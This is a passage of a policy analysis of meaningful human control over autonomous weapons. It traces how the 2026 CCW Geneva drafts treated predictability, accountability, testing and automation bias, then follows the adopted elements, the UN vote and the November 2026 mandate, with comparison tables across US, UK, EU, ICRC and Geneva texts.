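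## Understanding the weapon and answering for its use

A crew that cannot call its weapon back has to know beforehand what the weapon will do. Many lists of what human control requires therefore include an understanding of the weapon, which helps a commander prevent an unlawful strike. Many lists, such as Article 36's, also include accountability, which determines who answers for an unlawful strike after it happens.

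### Four technical terms

Several Geneva drafts required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The main treaties on the law of war don't define these words, which come from engineering and AI policy. Nottingham University's representative defined them for the expert group on 3 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. The table shortens the definitions and applies them to a radar-seeking munition.

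| Term | Meaning | Example | When it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | People can anticipate how the weapon will behave in foreseeable conditions | The crew knows that the seeker confuses one model of weather radar with a military radar | Before launch |
| Reliability | The probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the anticipated effects | The seeker picks the right emitter in 98 of 100 trials | Before launch |
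| Explainability | People can understand the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour | An engineer can tell which features of a signal made the seeker choose it | In design, and after a strike |
| Traceability | People can record, keep and reconstruct what the weapon received and did | A log preserves the signals and the software's choices | After a strike |

A weapon can be predictable without being reliable. If a seeker always mistakes one model of weather radar for a target, the crew can draw the search area to exclude every radar of that model. A seeker that makes a random error one time in a hundred may make fewer errors overall, but the crew cannot plan around them. The crew may therefore have more control over the first seeker.

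Pakistan's delegate gave the clearest account of why all four terms belong in a text on control. According to the United Nations transcript for 2 September, he argued that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if they can anticipate its behaviour and that behaviour is consistent, and that investigators cannot establish who was at fault unless designers have built in traceability and explainability.

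Explainability is the hardest of the four to require in full. France's delegate pointed out that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning. Even if nobody fully understands how a seeker works, a commander can reasonably use it in conditions where engineers have tested it well. Outside those conditions, its behavior is hard to predict from the test results, and an explanation of how it works would be much more useful.

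### In and out of the Geneva drafts

An early version of the GGE on LAWS's rolling text called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. After the paragraph was deleted, Human Rights Watch quoted this wording in its objection and asked for the paragraph to be restored. The group's December 2025 draft contained none of the four words, although it still required that users be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects.

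The July 2026 draft report used the terms again. According to the ICRC, it set requirements on all four and called for the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The chair then suggested removing "adequately", which he considered ambiguous, and extending the predictability requirement to the weapon's effects.

Removing the qualifier was probably a mistake, because the chair's wording gave opponents an easy argument against a standard that few delegations wanted. Türkiye's delegate objected that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system, or for any complex system. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" restored, and Pakistan later confirmed that it was not seeking absolute predictability.

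Other objections went further:

- Russia said that it did not understand what the terms meant or how states would apply them in practice. It offered to help define them.
- The United States said that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. It was willing to require testing for reliability if the text tied this to the rules on attacks.
- Israel saw no clear standard in "explainable" and "traceable", and feared that predictable effects implied more certainty than the law demands.
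- India could work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about the other two words, which have no common interpretation in IHL.

The complaint about vagueness is fair for "traceable". According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, the British delegate explained that engineers use the word for reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output, not for tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. She suggested referring simply to explainability. But vagueness is a reason to define a word, and Nottingham University's definitions were available for discussion the next day.

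The legal complaint is weaker against a predictability requirement. Switzerland's delegate asked how anyone could assess collateral damage without predicting a weapon's effects. Israel is right that the law judges commanders by what they could reasonably expect, and that surprises happen in war. Requiring adequate predictability is compatible with that, since the requirement concerns what users can expect, not what happens.

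The United States and Türkiye also belong to NATO, whose principles for military AI already include reliability, explainability and traceability. They can consistently accept these terms as political principles and refuse to make them conditions for using a weapon, but they can less easily argue that the terms have no usable meaning.

The chair's revised draft of 3 September dropped "explainable", restored "adequately" before "reliable", and kept "predictable" and "traceable". The United States said it would prefer to delete the whole subparagraph, and Israel agreed. Pakistan, Ireland, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru were among the states that wanted to keep it. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text removed all four terms.

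Much of their substance may remain elsewhere in the text. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security had suggested distributing the ideas across the text instead of listing them as labels. They wrote in their joint analysis that the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate already covered predictability, the paragraph on testing covered much of reliability, and the duty to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits covered explainability.

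Traceability had the least support elsewhere in the draft, so the two institutions proposed adding to the paragraph on investigations that states should keep records, such as operational logs, to let them review how a weapon functioned. The next day the chair cut that paragraph to what he called its essence, so he probably did not adopt the idea.

### Testing, legal review, training and interfaces

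The US directive and the Geneva drafts turn understanding into four kinds of practical work.

| Requirement | US directive | December 2025 rolling text |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Realistic tests, including against adversaries who adapt, must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as intended | States should test and evaluate, including through realistic simulations |
| Legal review | Lawyers review the weapon before formal development and again before fielding | States should review new weapons, and changes that significantly affect targeting functions or anticipated effects |
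| Training | The military services certify that operators have the necessary training | States should train personnel in the weapon's capabilities and limits in the expected circumstances |
| Interface | Trained operators can understand it, see the system's status and switch functions on and off | States should provide "understandable" interfaces |

The directive sets stricter requirements for testing and interfaces, and officials can refuse to approve a weapon that fails to meet them. The Geneva draft applies to more governments but uses only "should" for these four requirements. It also recommends that states reduce bias in data and over-reliance by operators.

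Testing can support less confidence than a clean record suggests. If a weapon makes no mistake in n independent trials, the highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p of roughly 3/n. After 300 trials without a mistake, the true error rate could still be about 1%. A truck-hunting drone that encounters 15 civilian look-alikes on each mission would then wrongly strike one about every seven missions. Demonstrating an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

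Few armies can afford 3,000 live trials, so they rely on simulations, which are useful as evidence only as far as they resemble combat. That is why delegates argued over the word "realistic". The chair had cut it because nobody had settled what made a simulation realistic. Ireland wanted it restored, warning that purely virtual simulations would not be enough, and the ICRC suggested simulations that are "representative" of the expected environment as far as feasible. Britain thought that forces might not need simulations if they could establish a weapon's performance in other ways.

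Another worry was that testing could be too realistic. The chair said that the group had adjusted the wording over time so that a battlefield would not become a testing ground, and Brazil cautioned against any change that might suggest it could. An army that fields an immature weapon to learn about its reliability from its mistakes would put civilians at risk.

Legal review has a firmer basis in existing law, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires the protocol's parties to conduct it. Türkiye, which is not a party, objected to importing the protocol's language. Ukraine's delegate replied that membership is a poor guide to practice, because some non-parties have effective review procedures and some parties have none.

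Software makes it difficult to decide when a review is complete. An update can change which signals a seeker treats as hostile without visibly changing the weapon. The September draft required a new review only if a change had a "substantial impact", but New Zealand noted that a state might need a review to find out whether the impact was substantial. The United States at first proposed a better test, based on whether a change could make the weapon unlawful or substantially alter the circumstances in which forces may lawfully use it. Brazil was interested, but by Thursday the American delegate was saying that he could not accept the draft's paragraph on modifications.

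### Whether operators notice a machine's mistakes

Training and interfaces are partly meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly accurate, and all had gauges they knew to be fully accurate. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had the aid caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

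The same problem can arise in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radar missile and destroyed it, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army trained such crews to react quickly and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. The inquiry also blamed other factors, including the missile-classification criteria and the aircraft's identification equipment, so the case does not show how much automation bias contributed.

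Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions to kill more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images labelled as enemies or civilians, then had to recall one image's label and decide whether to fire. A robot commented on their choice and let them change it. Its advice was random, but the participants did not know this.

The first experiment had 135 participants and the second had 423. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in about 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the unreliable advice to about 50% after it, no better than chance. Giving a person the final decision did not correct the robot's errors, because people often changed their answers to match its advice.

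A short introductory course on AI may not make operators more careful. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while over-reliance appeared among those with some knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The researchers did not assign people to levels of knowledge, so the results do not prove that training causes this pattern.

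These experiments have clear limits. The participants were students or members of the public, and no lives depended on their decisions. Random advice is also an extreme case, since an army is unlikely to field a targeting system with random output. Professional operators might do better with a system they know well, or they might do worse, because a system that is almost always right gives them little practice at noticing its errors.

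Even so, the results are a serious problem for definitions that rely on a supervising operator. The people in the robot experiment had the final say on every recommendation, so a rule that requires only a human decision, or the ability to override, would count them as in control. The evidence suggests that such a rule should also require proof that supervisors catch errors in practice. An army could insert false targets into exercises and measure how many its operators reject under realistic time pressure. It could also give operators a source of information independent of the weapon's software, such as a separate camera.

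The American delegate argued in Geneva that automation bias is "fundamentally a challenge for personnel" and belongs with the measures on responsibility. Ukraine counted reducing it among the precautions attackers must take, and wanted the text to say "must". The Ukrainian view fits the evidence better. Personnel matter, but a display that hides uncertainty or a procedure that allows a few seconds for each target will lead one operator after another to make the same mistake.

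The crew at the dawn launch has no recommendations to approve, so the risk of misplaced trust comes earlier, during planning. If its planners accept the manufacturer's figure for the seeker's accuracy without asking where the tests took place, nobody will correct any error once the weapon is in flight.

### Three clauses on accountability

The December rolling text contained three main clauses on accountability. States disagreed about each of them in September, but no delegation suggested that a machine could be held accountable.

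| Clause in the December 2025 draft | Main objections | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable, and cannot transfer this to machines | The United States wanted to separate "responsible" from "accountable" | Russia wanted both words in both halves of the sentence |
| States must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control | Türkiye wanted "should ensure" or "must uphold" | Bangladesh insisted on "must" |
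| States must ensure effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may violate IHL | Russia saw interference in internal affairs; the United States saw a good practice presented as an obligation | Pakistan said that each state could choose its own mechanism |

The clause on machines has the broadest support. In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's continued recognition of the principle, and Türkiye also supported it. But the clause does not identify which person is responsible. The American argument about wording is relevant to this gap, because a person can be responsible for a decision, in that it was theirs to make, without having done anything a court should hold them to account for.

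The chain of command helps to identify that person. If a named officer authorised the search area and another approved the launch, investigators know where to begin. Türkiye's delegate argued that the law has not settled who bears criminal responsibility when a weapon selects and engages a target without human intervention. Bangladesh accepted that commanders, programmers and manufacturers should not incur automatic liability, but did not want autonomy to become "a legal shield". These positions are compatible, because a state can promise to investigate and to prosecute where the elements of a crime are present without promising to hold someone criminally responsible for every wrongful strike.

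The chair told Türkiye that the draft included terms such as "traceability" because individual accountability is difficult to establish. Human Rights Watch does not list the accountability clauses among the provisions lost from the final text, so they probably survived in some form. If so, the group kept a commitment to accountability but deleted "traceability", the term for the records that investigators would need.

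Investigations matter even if nobody has committed a crime. Suppose a munition strikes a weather radar after a software update. Investigators who look only for a guilty commander may close the case, but by examining the log they could discover the fault and ground the other munitions. In the September draft, the investigation clause covered a state's own use of the weapons. Pakistan's delegate argued that customary law already includes a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations.

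### Whether accountability is part of control

The trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita is a useful test. He commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1945, when troops there killed tens of thousands of civilians in Manila and elsewhere. An American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control them. He argued that he had not ordered or known of the crimes, and that the American advance had cut his communications. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the United States had condemned Yamashita for failing to exercise command after its forces had done everything they could to destroy that command.

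Historians still dispute how much Yamashita knew and could have done. If his account was true, he was fully answerable for harm he had no means of preventing, so being answerable did not mean he had control. Later law moved towards Murphy's view. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander is liable for the crimes of subordinates only if he had effective control over them and failed to take reasonable measures within his power.

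That rule concerns soldiers, but the same reasoning applies to munitions. The manufacturer's update might have given the dawn crew's seeker a fault that no reasonable test would have found. If the commander signed the launch order, her government could decide that she must answer for the clinic the weapon hit. She would be fully accountable on paper, but her accountability would not have changed where the weapon struck. If this counted as human control, a government could meet the standard by naming somebody to blame.

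The best argument on the other side is that people who expect to answer for their decisions make them more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found some support for this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), where students made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But when Mosier and colleagues (1998) put 25 professional pilots in a simulator, imposed accountability made no significant difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

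Accountability can strengthen control, particularly when it reaches the engineers, testers and officials who can still change the weapon. Article 36 included accountability in its list with this wider system in mind. But accountability works only through people who have the means to act on their concern. A definition should require those means separately, and treat accountability as a duty that accompanies control but cannot replace it.

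## Earlier lists of common elements and the Geneva text of 2026

Researchers were looking for common elements in definitions of human control well before governments agreed on any. They could compare as many texts as they liked and keep whatever recurred, so their lists may include elements that no army would accept. The expert group in Geneva had to write its list by consensus, so a single government could remove an item by rejecting it. As a result, the Geneva list omits several elements that most governments wanted.

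### What researchers found in common

Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) is probably the most useful of these studies for a comparison of definitions. Kwik reviewed texts from 2013 to 2021 and combined their recurring ideas into five elements:

- Awareness: the people using the weapon know how it works and what surrounds the target.
- Weaponeering, a military term for matching a weapon and its settings to the effect the user wants.
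- Context control: people limit the circumstances in which the weapon operates.
- Prediction: they can anticipate what it will do there.
- Accountability: somebody answers for the result.

The elements depend on one another. A crew can predict the strikes fairly well if it knows its seeker, chooses a narrow target profile and keeps the search area small, so prediction depends largely on those steps. Accountability is separate from the other elements, as the Yamashita case showed.

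None of the five headings covers stopping a weapon after launch. A working data link might count as context control, but a munition that nobody can recall could still satisfy all five. The method is also weak because campaigners and academics publish far more about human control than defence ministries do, so an idea may recur often in the literature and still have little support among the governments that buy the weapons.

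In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof began instead with how armed forces select and attack targets with ordinary weapons. A pilot who releases a guided bomb may never see the target, because intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders have already identified it and approved the strike. Many people share the control, and most of them have finished their part before take-off. This is a good correction to the idea that a single operator controls the weapon. However, the staff in such a strike have usually studied a particular target, so their practice does not show that shared planning gives enough control when nobody has chosen the target.

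Amanda Musco Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), written for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, examined definitions under both IHL and human rights law. Most of the Geneva texts apply a narrower legal test.

Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think that any one level of control suits every weapon. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from the most human involvement to the least:

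1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target, but a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

The required level of human control would depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it behaves. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the two strictest levels the default and allow less control only where states had agreed on an exception, such as one for defences against incoming missiles.

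Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule resembles the British phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", but a British minister can decide what the context requires, whereas under their rule a government that wanted less control would first have to persuade other governments. States have not agreed on any such exceptions. The scale is also crude at its lower end. Like the label "out of the loop", the fifth level covers both a short search over open sea and a long one over a city, so distinguishing between them would depend mostly on the exceptions.

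In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared official definitions of the weapons rather than of human control. They found that governments and international organisations emphasised different features and so reached different views of the legal and ethical problems. They argued that a definition should address four aspects: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose of use. In their own definition, an autonomous weapon may operate with or without some form of human control. This wording avoids the circularity of the European Parliament's definition and leaves the amount of control to a separate rule.

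The accounts of control agree that users need to know the weapon and its surroundings, that people need to adapt its use to the circumstances, and that much of this happens before launch. They differ on whether someone must also be able to intervene later. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default requires a person to choose each target, while Kwik's headings do not mention intervention. None of these studies could provide a government's consent.

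### From guiding principles to a rolling text

The expert group's first list was eleven guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed in November 2019. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should also carry out legal reviews, assess risks, and consider the danger of terrorists acquiring the weapons. They should avoid describing the technology as if it were human.

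The principles refer to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. They do not require human control over a weapon or an attack. Their closest phrase, "a responsible chain of human command and control", describes military organisation. Almost any procedure, including a launch order, counts as interaction, which helps to explain why every government could accept the word.

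The group's 2023 report was more specific. States agreed that control was needed to uphold compliance with international law. They also agreed that, when necessary, they should limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Identifying elements first was meant to make any later negotiation easier. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced the rolling text in July 2024, according to RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore. He said afterwards that he had put the text together from governments' own proposals, and that it moved delegates from political positions towards legal, military and technical questions. The group met formally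 for a total of 30 days and held many informal consultations, according to the United Nations transcript of his report to the parties.

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version of the text from November 2024, revisions from March and May 2025, and two more versions of the section describing the weapons from a single week that September. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, records that delegates also discussed wording from the ICRC on the critical functions that week. So after a decade of talks, the group still spent a good part of its time deciding which weapons the text was about.

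By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had "provisionally found consensus" on a full draft. On 28 January the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained his latest changes to the observers, who include states outside the CCW, international organisations and campaigners (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). When the parties met in March, he told Reuters that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026).

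### The July draft and the revision of 3 September

The chair circulated a draft of the group's final report on 7 July 2026. As the ICRC (2026) described it, paragraphs 31 to 34 set out prohibitions, including one on using the weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control, and listed four measures for achieving them.

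The final session began on 31 August. After three days of argument over individual clauses, in den Bosch issued a revised draft on the Thursday morning. The largest change was the deletion of the old paragraph 34. He said that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while the softer "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He therefore left the matter to possible future negotiations.

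Austria's delegate said the deleted paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The ICRC counted it among the prohibitions, so it probably barred states from making the weapons that the neighbouring paragraphs forbade them to use. If so, deleting it was a considerable loss, because a ban on manufacture applies years before any attack, when refusing is much easier.

The chair's other changes were smaller. He replaced a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon with a duty to ensure that it "can be understood", since nobody can guarantee that an operator will understand it. He also reworded several paragraphs so that governments with different treaty obligations could accept them.

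The first reactions, in the United Nations transcript for that day, were mostly favourable. South Korea, France and Canada could accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland called it a "possible landing zone" but also a minimum. Brazil said further dilution would be untenable, and Belgium's delegate said "the only way to build from here is up". Armenia regretted that the draft contained nothing on the transfer of these weapons or the risk of their diversion. Russia wanted more fine-tuning, and the American delegate described the remaining work as a technical exercise in stating the law accurately.

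The warnings about dilution had limited effect. Thursday's draft still required weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable, but the text adopted the following night contained none of these terms. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but it joined the consensus, as did Belgium and Brazil. All three wanted an agreed text to take to the November conference, which gave them little leverage over governments willing to accept no text.

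### The night of the adoption

On Friday evening the chair asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention of treating a deadline as if it had not yet passed. This probably explains why accounts differ on the date. In den Bosch told the parties that the group adopted its report on 4 September, while Human Rights Watch reported that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. UNODA (2026) lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

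Before the adoption, the chair recorded several understandings about paragraph 25, which characterises the weapons. Under these understandings, the characterisation is a working one and depends on what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose of its design. He noted that the group had considered proposals based on function and purpose but had not adopted them. Here states departed from Taddeo and Blanchard, who treated purpose as essential.

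The choice is sensible, because a manufacturer can describe a weapon's purpose however it likes. A drone might normally wait for an operator's approval but also have a mode in which it selects and attacks targets by itself. Its maker could not take it outside the characterisation by calling that mode a backup. The same drone might still qualify for money from the European Defence Fund, which requires only the possibility of control. The two results are compatible because the EU text sets conditions for funding, while the Geneva text sets the scope of a discussion.

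Türkiye then stated its own understanding of the text. Besides its reservations about constant control and Additional Protocol I, its delegate said that her government accepted the text only as "a technical reference". It could join the consensus only because the report's recommendations included qualifiers about the elements' legal effect. She described paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to later revision. She asked for her statement to appear in the meeting's record, and the chair agreed, according to the United Nations transcript.

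A list that the parties accept by consensus might serve as evidence of how they interpret existing law, even though it is not binding. Türkiye's statement makes the list difficult to use in this way against Türkiye. It does not change the text for other governments, which can still say that the elements describe duties they already have.

### What the human control paragraphs contain

The transcripts and Human Rights Watch's account give the substance of the adopted paragraphs on human control, but not their full wording. The best guide is the summary that in den Bosch gave to the conference's preparatory committee the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, he described three parts.

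According to the chair's summary, the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch gives the standard as IHL alone, but the chair's phrase is the compromise from the CCW's preamble and is probably the exact wording. His summary is also evidence that the final text put "control" first and attached "human" to "judgement".

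The text then specifies how people exercise this control and judgement, but In den Bosch did not repeat that specification. All the versions discussed that week allowed people to exercise control indirectly, which is consistent with Türkiye's reading. It is less clear whether the final sentence kept Ireland's idea that people must remain able to act on their judgement while the weapon operates.

The text then lists practical measures, including a rule on changes to the weapon's mission, which Türkiye cited as paragraph 36(d). Thursday's draft included a responsible chain of command, limits on the weapon's operation and probably some provision for deactivating it, and no account of the final text mentions their removal. The clause on limits probably follows the 2023 report closely. If so, the group ended up with roughly the limits it had accepted three years earlier, but under a firmer requirement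 of control.

The drafts are easier to compare by subject than by paragraph number, because the numbering changed. The rule on changes to the mission was numbered 7C in December 2025, 37(d) in the draft of 3 September and 36(d) a day later.

The table follows the main provisions from the drafts to the adopted report. For most changes, there is no published record of who insisted on them in the informal talks, so the last column gives the positions delegations took in open meetings.

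| Provision | Outcome | Who wanted the change, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation of the weapons | Kept, on the basis of capability | Unnamed delegations had proposed tests of purpose or primary function, which the group did not adopt |
| Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law | Kept | |
| Human judgement and control | Kept as "control and human judgement" | The chair proposed the new order; Israel, Britain and the United States supported it |
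| Applicable law | Narrowed to the law applicable in armed conflict | The United States proposed the phrase; Türkiye and Israel had wanted IHL alone |
| Limits on types of target, area and duration | Probably kept, close to the 2023 wording | China had wanted to keep only types of target |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Removed on 1 September | The chair; Denmark welcomed it |
| Use only against "military objects" | Removed by July | |
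| Human authorisation for changes to the mission | Kept, for "material" changes | New Zealand had proposed "materially" |
| Understanding the weapon | Softened, so that its use and effects "can be understood" | The chair |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Removed | The United States and Israel wanted to delete the subparagraph |
| Ethical considerations | Removed | Israel thought the measure mixed too many concepts; the United States suggested assessing civilian harm instead |
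| Design, development and manufacture | References removed | Delegations that would not accept "shall" in the old paragraph 34 |
| Investigations | Shortened to what the chair called the essence | Russia had objected to interference in internal affairs |
| Responsibility and accountability | Kept | |

The open meetings partly support Human Rights Watch's complaint that Russia and the United States weakened the text. The United States wanted several of the deletions, but Israel and Türkiye asked for many of the same changes, and the chair made some cuts himself to secure agreement.

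The draft keeps more of Kwik's five elements than the list of deletions suggests. Accountability survived, and limits on targets and circumstances probably did too. Awareness became a requirement that a weapon's use and effects can be understood. Prediction lost its own clause, but the draft's ban on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate serves much the same purpose, if that ban survived the final night unchanged. Human Rights Watch says the text still restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law, which suggests that the ban did survive, at least in substance.

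The text is weaker on when these duties begin. Most references to design and development are gone, so it does less to prevent weapons that leave their users unable to exercise control. In den Bosch said, however, that the measures for reducing risk apply at various stages of a weapon's life, so the text still covers some earlier stages, including legal review, which takes place before an army fields the weapon.

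### The October vote

The report recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, the meeting of all CCW parties that November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. The second recommendation mattered more because governments disagreed about what the group should do next. Russia told the preparatory committee that the group should remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied, in effect, that "another deliberative mandate" would solve nothing, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

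Support for negotiations had been growing for some time. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Human Rights Watch put the figures at 76 states and 70 parties by the end of the September session. Those 70 are about 55% of the 128 CCW parties. The CCW does not vote on such questions, so a majority is not enough to begin negotiations.

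The General Assembly votes on resolutions, and in October its First Committee approved one on autonomous weapons. The ICRC, as quoted by A News, described the resolution as a call by 163 states "to negotiate an instrument". That is roughly five in six of the Assembly's 193 members.

A vote for the First Committee resolution commits a government to very little, because the resolution binds nobody and names no text that would have to become law. The 76 states had gone further by accepting a particular draft as the basis for talks. "Instrument" is also a broader word than "treaty" and would include a political declaration. Even so, the 163 votes are strong evidence that support for new rules extends beyond campaigners and a few small states. Few states are opposed, but they include some of the countries most likely to build the weapons.

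### The November mandate

The five-day Review Conference ended in the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. The parties agreed that the expert group would spend two years, until the end of 2028, developing an instrument and would recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

Most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties chose a word that English-language reports give as "elaborate" or "develop". The conference's Swiss president said the group would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can regulate,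 a division known as the two-tier approach.

Reactions were divided in familiar ways. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also reports.

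The CCW's history suggests that the choice of verb matters less than the campaigners fear. In December 2002 the parties told their experts to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, the unexploded shells and bombs that fighting leaves behind, without specifying that it would be binding. They adopted a binding protocol less than a year later. In 2007 they agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions, but after four years they had not reached an agreement. Dozens of states, many of which had already joined a stricter treaty outside the CCW, rejected the final draft as too weak.

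The cluster munitions case is the more worrying precedent for autonomous weapons. The consensus rule gives a veto both to governments that want no new law and to those that would rather have no protocol than a weak one. In September, Austria, Belgium and Brazil accepted a text they considered the bare minimum, partly because it was not binding and they expected to improve it. They may be less willing to accept the same wording in 2028 if it is about to become law.

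## A common set of key elements, tested on two weapons

The instrument that the expert group is due to develop by the end of 2028 will have to work alongside rules that armed forces already follow. A common set of elements is therefore most useful if those elements already appear in texts that governments use. Five sources cover most of the range of definitions: the US directive, the British position, the EU's texts, the ICRC's position and the elements that the expert group adopted in September 2026.

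### Five sources compared

The comparison uses three marks:

- "Required" means that a text makes the element a condition for using, building or funding a weapon. The text itself need not be binding, and the duty may apply only where it is feasible.
- "Factor" means that a text lists the element as one possible measure, or lets the circumstances decide whether a force needs it.
- "Absent" means that a text does not mention the element, which is not the same as rejecting it.

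The British column combines the 2022 policy statement, whose ethical principles include understanding and reliability, with what British delegates said in Geneva. The EU column covers the sentences on human control in the Parliament's resolutions, the diplomatic statements and the defence-fund rule. An element gets a mark there if any one of these sources requires it. The September column relies on the chair's summary, delegates' statements and the earlier drafts. Its practical measures count as factors because the group probably left open whether they are mandatory.

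| Element | US directive | UK position | EU texts | ICRC position | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement about the attack | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Control over the weapon or its effects, direct or indirect | Required, in substance | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| People who answer for the decision | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
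| Users who understand the weapon | Required | Required | Absent | Required | Required |
| Testing and legal review | Required | Required | Absent | Required | Required, at least for legal review |
| Limits on area and duration | Required | Factor | Absent | Required | Factor |
| Limits on types of target | Absent | Factor | Absent | Required | Factor |
| Human authorisation of changes to the mission | Required, for area and time | Absent | Absent | Required | Factor |
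| Ability to intervene after activation | Factor | Factor | Required, by the Parliament | Required, where feasible | Factor |
| Cap on the number of engagements | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Probably absent; in the drafts until 1 September |
| Use only against military objectives by nature | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent; a similar limit was in the December draft |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent |
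| A human decision on each target | Absent | Absent | Required, by the Parliament | Absent | Absent |

Some of these marks are debatable. The directive does not use the word "control", but its clause on keeping to the commander's intended time and area amounts to control. If only the word itself counted, the directive's mark would change and control would no longer be common to all five sources.

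The American directive also meets the accountability element less fully than its mark suggests. It requires users to take appropriate care, which is not quite the same as making them answer for the result. For weapons that use AI, it also incorporates the department's ethical principles, under which personnel remain responsible.

The mark for legal review in the September column is based on Türkiye's statement just before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those worded with "must". The December draft had used "should", so this requirement seems to have become firmer while others were being dropped.

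The December draft by the GGE on LAWS also mentioned limits on the number of engagements, but the chair cut that reference on 1 September. It probably stayed out. Even if the final talks restored it, only the ICRC and the September elements would mention such limits. The draft's restriction to "military objects" was gone by July.

### A narrow set and a wider set

The narrow set contains the elements that all five sources require in some form: judgement, control and accountability. All five also require weapons to comply with IHL, but the set omits this because compliance is the purpose of control rather than part of it.

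The wider set adds six elements that at least three of the sources mention and some governments resist. The United States resists a general duty to understand the weapon, Türkiye resists the protocol's rules on legal review, and China resists limits on area and duration. Canada and Australia resist making limits on targets mandatory in every case. Israel resists human authorisation of lawful changes to a mission, and Singapore resists a duty to intervene in air defence.

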